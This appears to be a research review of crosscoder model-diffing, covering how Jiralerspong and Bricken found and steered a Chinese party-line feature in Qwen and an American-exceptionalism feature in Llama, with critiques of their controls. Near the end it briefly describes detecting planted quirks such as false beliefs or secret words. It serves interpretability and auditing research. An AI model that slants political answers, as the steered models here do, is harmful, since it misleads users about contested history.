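Before relying on the exclusive features, Jiralerspong and Bricken checked that the shared ones matched between the models. They made a persona vector for sycophancy in Llama by the usual method and found the ten shared features closest to it. They then built a vector for Qwen from a weighted average of those features' directions in Qwen. Steering with it made Qwen flatter users much as the original vector had made Llama do. The closest single feature had a cosine similarity of only 0.38 to the original vector, so the crosscoder had not simply learned one "sycophancy" feature.

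For the exclusive features, they wanted a test that didn't depend on the crosscoder. They trained a separate linear map that translates Llama's activations into Qwen's and another for the opposite direction. To score a Llama feature, they translated its direction into Qwen's space, steered both models at 11 strengths, and gave them open prompts such as "What's on your mind?" Claude rated how similar the effects were, from 1 (completely different) to 5 (nearly identical), and

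exclusivity = 6 − similarity

All five political features got the maximum score of 5, but so did many others. A random sample of those others included features for hiking trails and severe winter weather in Llama, and for installing software on Ubuntu and the phrase "building materials" in Qwen. Both models can presumably write about hiking and building materials, which casts doubt on what the score means.

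One of the paper's examples suggests an explanation. Steering Llama with a feature for floating islands made it describe itself as a floating island resort. Steering Qwen with the translated feature made it repeat "the user is the user". Claude correctly rated these outputs as completely different, but they probably differ because the translation produced a meaningless direction. Qwen may have its own direction for floating islands that the linear map didn't find.

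Jiralerspong and Bricken use "exclusive" to describe a model's representation of a concept, not the concept itself. Llama may well represent the party's views; they claim only that it has no single direction corresponding to Qwen's. On their measure, the dedicated crosscoder did better than the standard one, with more of its exclusive features scoring 5 and fewer scoring 1. But a high score can't show that a difference matters to users, so the steering tests are the main evidence.

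### Steering the party-line feature

The researchers steered Qwen while it answered 30 questions on sensitive subjects, including the 1989 protests in Tiananmen Square, the Uyghurs in Xinjiang and the origins of COVID-19. They used the formula

h' = h + α · m · d

where d is the feature's direction and m is its highest activation anywhere in the training data. At α = 1, the push is therefore as strong as the feature's own contribution on the text that activates it most. They tried values from −4 to +4. Claude scored each answer for coherence and for alignment with the Chinese government, from 1 for open discussion of the subject to 5 for obvious propaganda.

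Amplifying the feature raised the alignment score and suppressing it lowered the score, while the answers stayed coherent. Qwen normally refused to answer when asked about the significance of 4 June 1989. With the feature suppressed (α = −1.5), it described peaceful protests for political reform, the use of the military against them and reports of civilian casualties. With the feature amplified (α = +2), it said the government's actions had been aimed at "maintaining social stability and national unity".

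Qwen didn't refuse every question. When asked about democracy in Hong Kong, it normally repeated the official position. With the feature mildly suppressed (α = −0.5), it said that a 2021 change to the electoral system had limited political pluralism and that the authorities had used the National Security Law to prosecute critics. The feature therefore affects both whether Qwen refuses and how slanted its answers are. The judge's scale partly hides this, because a smooth refusal scores 3, halfway between frank discussion and propaganda.

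These results are better evidence about Qwen's normal behaviour than amplification alone would be, because suppressing the feature changed what the model usually does. They still aren't a strict test of whether the feature is necessary, because suppression subtracts a fixed amount however active the feature is. If the feature was at 30% of its maximum during the Hong Kong question, subtracting 50% would leave it at −20%, and some of the candour might come from that negative activation. Proper ablation would subtract exactly what the feature was contributing, zᵢdᵢ. Jiralerspong and Bricken don't report how active the feature was on the 30 questions, so the size of the overshoot is unknown.

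*Refusal Steering* (2025) provides some independent support from a larger model in the same family, Qwen3-Next-80B, using an ordinary steering vector instead of a crosscoder. The model normally refused to answer when asked what young Chinese people think of their country's political system. With steering, it gave a balanced answer rather than an anti-Chinese one.

### The same steering in the other model, and questions about other countries

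Jiralerspong and Bricken next steered each model with the other's feature. The party-line feature had almost no effect on Llama. The American exceptionalism feature left Qwen's score at 20%, the lowest value on that scale.

This looks like a strong control, but its strength depends on what the researchers added to the other model, which the paper doesn't specify. A reserved feature has no direction in the other model by design, so the crosscoder's own vector there would be zero and adding it could have no effect. Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test in *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* and treated the lack of any effect as a check that their code worked. If Jiralerspong and Bricken used the linear map instead, the result is more informative, but a poor translation could also explain it.

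The other control tested whether the features are specific to particular countries or represent propaganda and national pride in general. When the researchers amplified the party-line feature and asked about controversies outside China, Qwen wrote about the Communist Party. When they amplified the American feature and told Llama to describe China, India or Italy, it wrote about the United States, calling it "a global superpower" and "a melting pot of cultures". So neither feature is a general one for praising whatever country is being discussed.

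The American examples used very strong pushes, though, from 4 times the feature's natural maximum for China to 10 times for India. On questions about the United States, half the natural maximum was enough to change the answer. At the higher strengths the text became repetitive, and Italy's answer turned into an endless list of "the world's most powerful" things. These examples are therefore better evidence of which subject the direction leads to than of how Llama would use it.

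Amplifying the three narrower Qwen features also changed the model's response to a prompt with no political content. With the Taiwan feature at three times its maximum, Qwen responded to "What's on your mind?" by declaring that it was "the only legitimate government of China". Suppressing these features on that prompt had no interpretable effect, unsurprisingly, because the normal answer contained no party line to remove.

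### American exceptionalism in Llama

The judge's scores for belief in American superiority rose steadily as Llama's feature for American exceptionalism was amplified, and the text stayed coherent at lower steering strengths. Suppressing the feature "has no notable effect", according to Anthropic.

The feature is therefore sufficient to produce patriotic answers, but there is no evidence that it is necessary for anything Llama normally writes. Llama may have another mechanism that produces the same answers, or the feature may be almost inactive on ordinary questions, so that suppressing it has little effect.

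The second explanation fits the examples better because Llama's normal answers aren't especially patriotic. When asked which nation is the pinnacle of human achievement, it called the question subjective and suggested Singapore, Norway, Switzerland, Finland and Canada. With the feature set to half its natural maximum, it listed the United States as the leader in economic power, military power, innovation, human rights and culture. Bladon and Bent similarly found that the chat version of Llama 3 showed no particular preference for the United States in its disputes with China.

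Citing the feature as the reason Llama favours America would therefore be a mistake. A system prompt written for a patriotic website or a request for a Fourth of July speech might activate it. Suppressing the feature on such prompts would be a fairer test of whether Llama ever relies on it.

Qwen's Taiwan answers show a similar pattern. It normally answered questions about Taiwan's status with both Beijing's claim and the fact that Taiwan governs itself. Mild suppression changed little, while amplification produced only the official position. The effect of suppression depends on how much of the trait the normal answer contains, so the contrast between Qwen and Llama may reflect their default answers more than a difference between their features.

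### Repeat runs and the DeepSeek model

Training a crosscoder involves chance, so a second run on the same models can produce different features. Anthropic reports that the party-line feature appeared in all five of its runs and the American exceptionalism feature in four. Three of the runs used the 5% sections with different random seeds, and the other two used smaller sections.

| Feature | 1% | 3% | 5%, first | 5%, second | 5%, third |
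|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party line (Qwen) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| American exceptionalism (Llama) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Loans to developing countries (Qwen) | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Hong Kong (Qwen) | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Taiwan (Qwen) | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |

A standard crosscoder also found a version of the party-line feature, but it ranked 1,898th in exclusivity to Qwen, so anyone checking only the top thousand features would have missed it.

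Deciding whether two runs found the same feature takes some judgment. In the second 5% run, the party-line feature is described as covering authoritarian governments, censorship and human rights violations, particularly under communist regimes. In the 3% run, the feature counted as American exceptionalism is described as covering persuasive rhetoric and strong claims in American politics. These features might have the same effects as the originals, but the descriptions match less closely than "five out of five" suggests.

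A second comparison, between OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, produced another party-line feature. Strengthening it made the DeepSeek model's answers follow the party line more closely, and suppressing it made them follow it less. Neither change had much effect on OpenAI's model. When asked about the Uyghurs, the DeepSeek model normally called them an integral part of China's "multi-ethnic family". With the feature suppressed, it wrote that they had experienced discrimination and marginalisation. The effect was weaker on population control. With the feature suppressed, the model acknowledged an ageing population and a gender imbalance but still wrote that the government had dealt with them.

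This repeat is useful but not independent, because DeepSeek made this model by training the base version of Qwen3-8B on reasoning generated by its own much larger model, R1-0528. Two models that started from the same weights might easily have similar features.

How far the finding applies to newer models is also uncertain. Frank tracked answers on subjects sensitive to the party across three generations of Qwen. Refusals rose from Qwen 2.5 to Qwen3, then dropped to zero in Qwen3.5. The answers the models did give moved steadily closer to the official line, reaching the top of Frank's scale in Qwen3.5. A refusal like the one about 4 June is therefore typical of Qwen3 but not of Qwen3.5, which answers in the party's terms. Whether one feature still controls those answers is an open question.

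### Features that looked meaningful and did little

Some features had promising descriptions, but steering with them produced no clear and consistent change. Qwen's section included one for the persecution of the spiritual movement Falun Gong and one for the origins of COVID-19. Llama's had one for conflicts involving Native Americans and one for rhetoric that presents the media, Democrats and technology companies as enemies of conservative values. Jiralerspong and Bricken suspect that these features are narrower parts of the broader features, or merely accompany them.

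The researchers emphasise that most of the other exclusive features don't correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. Qwen's and Llama's sections each had features for hacking techniques, sexual content, violence, bad medical advice and attempts to get round safety rules, and both models refuse such requests in similar ways. The researchers think the two networks may do the same job with different internal arrangements, so the crosscoder classifies each arrangement as unique. The political features weren't paired in this way, as Llama had no exclusive feature for the Chinese party line and Qwen had none for American exceptionalism.

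For this reason Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend the tool only for a first pass. It produces a long list of candidates, which researchers shorten using automatic descriptions. They then use steering and ordinary behavioural tests to find out which of the remaining candidates are real. Without these tests, thousands of spurious differences would remain.

Shportko and colleagues ran the most thorough outside test of the design so far. They used 36 dedicated crosscoders and 12 standard ones to compare the base version of Qwen 2.5 3B with a version trained by reinforcement learning to call software tools. In a dedicated crosscoder, amplifying one feature reserved for the trained model raised the share of correctly chosen tools by 65 percentage points. With a standard crosscoder, the gain was 70 points but required 33 features. The dedicated crosscoder therefore concentrated the skill in fewer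 features but did not give stronger control overall.

The reserved features didn't capture the whole skill. When the team replaced the base model's activations with the crosscoder's reconstruction of them, the base model chose the right tool 6.8% of the time on average, up from 0%. Some of what the other model had learned must have come through the shared features. If the same happens with politics, some of Qwen's party line could be in the shared features, and a search of only the reserved ones would miss it.

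*A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) raises a related problem with shared features in standard crosscoders. A crosscoder calculates feature strengths from both models' activations together, so two features can look like a good match only because their strengths come from the same combined data. Calculating the strengths from one model at a time reduced one measure of how well the models' features matched from 0.79 to zero.

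### Where the features came from

Jiralerspong and Bricken make no claim about where the features came from. Alibaba may have deliberately trained Qwen to follow the party line, or Qwen may have picked up the tendency unintentionally from its training text and example answers. Both would produce the same kind of feature, so comparing two companies' finished models can't show which one happened.

The DeepSeek result doesn't settle this, because the model's feature could equally come from the Qwen base model it shares with Qwen3-8B or from R1's answers. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that R1's censorship passes to models trained on its outputs.

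Comparing Qwen3-8B with its own base version would work better. If the party-line feature existed only in the chat version, post-training must have created it or changed it substantially. This is plausible because an earlier Qwen model began to favour China in disputes only after post-training. Jiralerspong and Bricken tried such comparisons in preliminary experiments but ran into "mirror features", near-copies of the same feature in both models' exclusive sections.

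When Mishra-Sharma and colleagues compared base and fine-tuned models earlier, they found almost equal numbers of features exclusive to each, and the interpretable ones were about similar things. They suspect that fine-tuning often adjusts a feature without replacing it. For example, a base model might have a feature for an assistant refusing a request, and in the chat model the same feature might also respond to the request itself. The crosscoder can't represent these slightly different patterns with one shared feature, so it learns one for each model. Someone reading the list of exclusive features would then wrongly conclude that fine-tuning had removed one refusal feature and added another.

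Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025), in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, found another source of false differences in Gemma 2 2B. A standard crosscoder reported thousands of features that existed only in the chat model. When they calculated how much of each feature was needed to rebuild each model's activations, most of these "chat-only" features turned out to be present in both models. The penalty on feature strength caused this, because it could push a weak direction in the base model to zero. Replacing the penalty with a rule that keeps a fixed number of the strongest features removed the false ones. Jiralerspong and Bricken's crosscoder already works that way, but it still produced mirror features.

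Dumas and colleagues had more success with a simpler method. They trained a sparse autoencoder directly on the difference between the chat and base activations, which excludes whatever the two models have in common. They then fed base activations into the later layers of the chat model and measured how much of the gap to the chat model's real output each method could close. The crosscoder closed 60% of the gap and the simpler method closed 88%. Subtraction works only if both models use the same coordinates for their activations, which is roughly true of a base model and its chat version but not of Llama and Qwen.

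*Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) combines the two ideas. It reports that existing crosscoders, including the dedicated version, miss the important features when fine-tuning has changed something narrow. Its version adds a loss term for predicting the difference between the two models' activations using only features outside the shared section. In ten models with a known quirk, such as a false belief or a secret word, it found features that controlled the quirk.

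They also steered the base model with each feature to see if the ability was already dormant there. Doing this with Qwen's party-line feature would be a natural next step in tracing its origin. But each of those ten models had learned one narrow thing, while ordinary post-training changes almost everything about how a model answers. The method may not be able to pick out the party line among the other changes.
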